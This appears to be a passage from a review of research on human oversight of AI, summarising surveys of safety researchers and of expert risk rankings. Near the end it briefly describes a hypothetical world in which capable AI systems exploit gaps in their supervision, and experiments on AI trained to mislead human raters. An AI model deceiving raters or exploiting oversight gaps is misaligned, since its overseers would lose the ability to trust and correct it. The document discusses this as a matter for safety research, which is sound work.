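Findings about people will probably last longer than findings about particular models. People tire and struggle to spot rare errors whichever model they supervise. But the share of wrong answers they accept depends on how plausible those answers are, so a new model can change it immediately. Researchers can plan for this by designing experiments that others can cheaply repeat with each major model. For example, a company can plant errors for its reviewers to find and estimate their miss rate again every month.

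### What AI safety researchers think of studying people

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked researchers in AI safety and AI ethics what they thought of research on people. They surveyed 93 and interviewed 17, mostly recruited through a conference on safe and ethical AI. Among those surveyed, 32 did technical research, 26 combined technical and social research, 25 worked on governance and ten on philosophy or ethics. About 71% were academics, and only seven worked in industry.

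The interviewees thought that research on people could supply evidence nothing else could about whether AI harms or benefits its users and whether designers' assumptions about them are correct. One technical researcher who had worked on preventing bad outputs realised that the hardest part was deciding what counted as bad. Several interviewees criticised automated benchmarks for reducing harm to an arbitrary score. Some also wanted long interviews and other qualitative research, because an average effect doesn't explain how people come to harm.

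The interviewees also saw limits to experiments with human participants. Researchers can't recruit new participants every time a company updates its model, and simulations may be more practical for studying effects on a whole population. Some existing experiments have poor controls or don't answer the question they pose. One interviewee objected to how experiments measure trust in AI, a known problem because trust questionnaires are only weakly related to one another.

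Survey participants rated how useful different methods would be for four risks. Some methods involved people, such as testing a feature with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Bo and colleagues estimated how strongly researchers preferred the methods that involved people, in points on a five-point scale. The values below are sums of their estimates, and a negative number means researchers preferred the methods that did not involve people.

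| Risk | Combined technical and social researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Loss of programming skills | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Human extinction | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Loss of languages | 0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers valued these methods less but still preferred them for biased decisions, a serious risk that is already present. The values are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the two groups differ by the same amount for every risk. They also depend on the examples used. For extinction, the methods involving people seem to have been attempts by experts to make a model misbehave and interviews with teams that had deployed powerful systems. Neither tests how well people supervise AI, so the low values are weak evidence about the experiments UK AISI wants.

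Researchers in every field thought they should be doing more studies of people. They also rated how much various obstacles had hindered them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

| Obstacle | Technical researchers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty about how to do it | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.7 |
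| Ethics approval | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Doubts about the value of such research therefore mattered less than practical difficulties, even to technical researchers. One interviewee abandoned a planned $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Studies can attract fraudulent participants, and doctors and other specialists are hard to recruit. Non-profit organisations and companies may have no ethics committee to review experiments.

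Other obstacles came from colleagues. Some supervisors discouraged their students from doing research that involved people, and one student planned to hide such work in a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. Another avoided it for fear that theoretical colleagues would dismiss it as "woman" research.

Bo and colleagues want funders to allow for the higher cost and to describe their grants in ways that welcome such proposals. They criticise the Alignment Project for mainly targeting technical work. This is only partly fair, because UK AISI published a detailed agenda for cognitive science, though the projects it showcased were mainly technical. They also warn against "human-washing", which means adding participants to a paper to make it look rigorous. Requiring a user study in every safety paper could encourage this.

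The sample probably makes the field look more receptive to research on people than it is. Participants volunteered for a study of the subject, most of the 17 interviewees had some experience with such research, and few came from industry. The researchers who ran the study also specialise in how people and AI interact. Even among these sympathetic participants, technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines.

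### Where overreliance ranks

A funder also has to compare overreliance with other risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did this with a *Delphi survey*, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries.

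Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 risks by expected severity over the next five years, but eighth when each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest expected severity, while experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern.

The two rankings came from different groups. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but everyone could choose among all 24 risks when naming their main concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more noticeable to people outside the specialty, or that experts worry about harms the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The scale described catastrophe using examples such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a cyberattack that reaches those levels is easier to imagine than a gradual loss of medical skill that does.

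Research on overreliance may also be valuable despite the risk's low rank. The survey treated each risk separately, but overreliance can contribute to several of the others. If an engineer approves an AI agent's command without reading it and the command starts a cyberattack, an expert might count the damage under cyberattacks, even though better oversight would have prevented it. To set priorities, a funder would need to know how much harm a project could prevent across all 24 risks, but the survey didn't cover how well any particular measure works.

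### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers can test whether a monitor catches more dangerous actions than a person does, check whether a finding from GPT-4o holds for a newer model, and count job openings. The hardest factual question is what kind of problem alignment is, and Irving described two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", capable AI systems find and exploit any gap in their instructions or supervision, so a safety measure has to withstand deliberate attack. In "Basinland", training can bring a model the rest of the way to good behaviour if it starts close enough, and several imperfect measures can add up to a good one.

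Behavioural research would be useful in either world, but the experiments would differ. In Basinland, a method that raises raters' accuracy from 62% to 67% is worthwhile. In Adversaria, the average matters less than the worst case, so researchers would need to test whether the method still works when an AI has been trained to mislead the raters. Most experiments on reliance use a system's ordinary errors, or errors that the researchers chose, so they provide little evidence about a system that chooses when to mislead people.

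The disagreement over methods in the survey by Bo and colleagues also seems partly factual. Technical researchers and those who combined technical and social research gave the four risks similar severity ratings but differed over the value of studying people. They could narrow that difference by agreeing in advance on what experimental result would change their minds. For example, they could use an automated benchmark and a user trial to predict how often a new model will mislead people, then check which prediction was closer.

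Other disagreements depend on values. Saeri and colleagues say of their own results that better evidence could settle much of the disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI, but that views on who should be responsible depend largely on how people think blame and duty should work. Evidence also can't settle how to weigh a small chance of human extinction against widespread harm that is already happening, or whether doctors lose something important when they can no longer work without AI, even if their patients do better.
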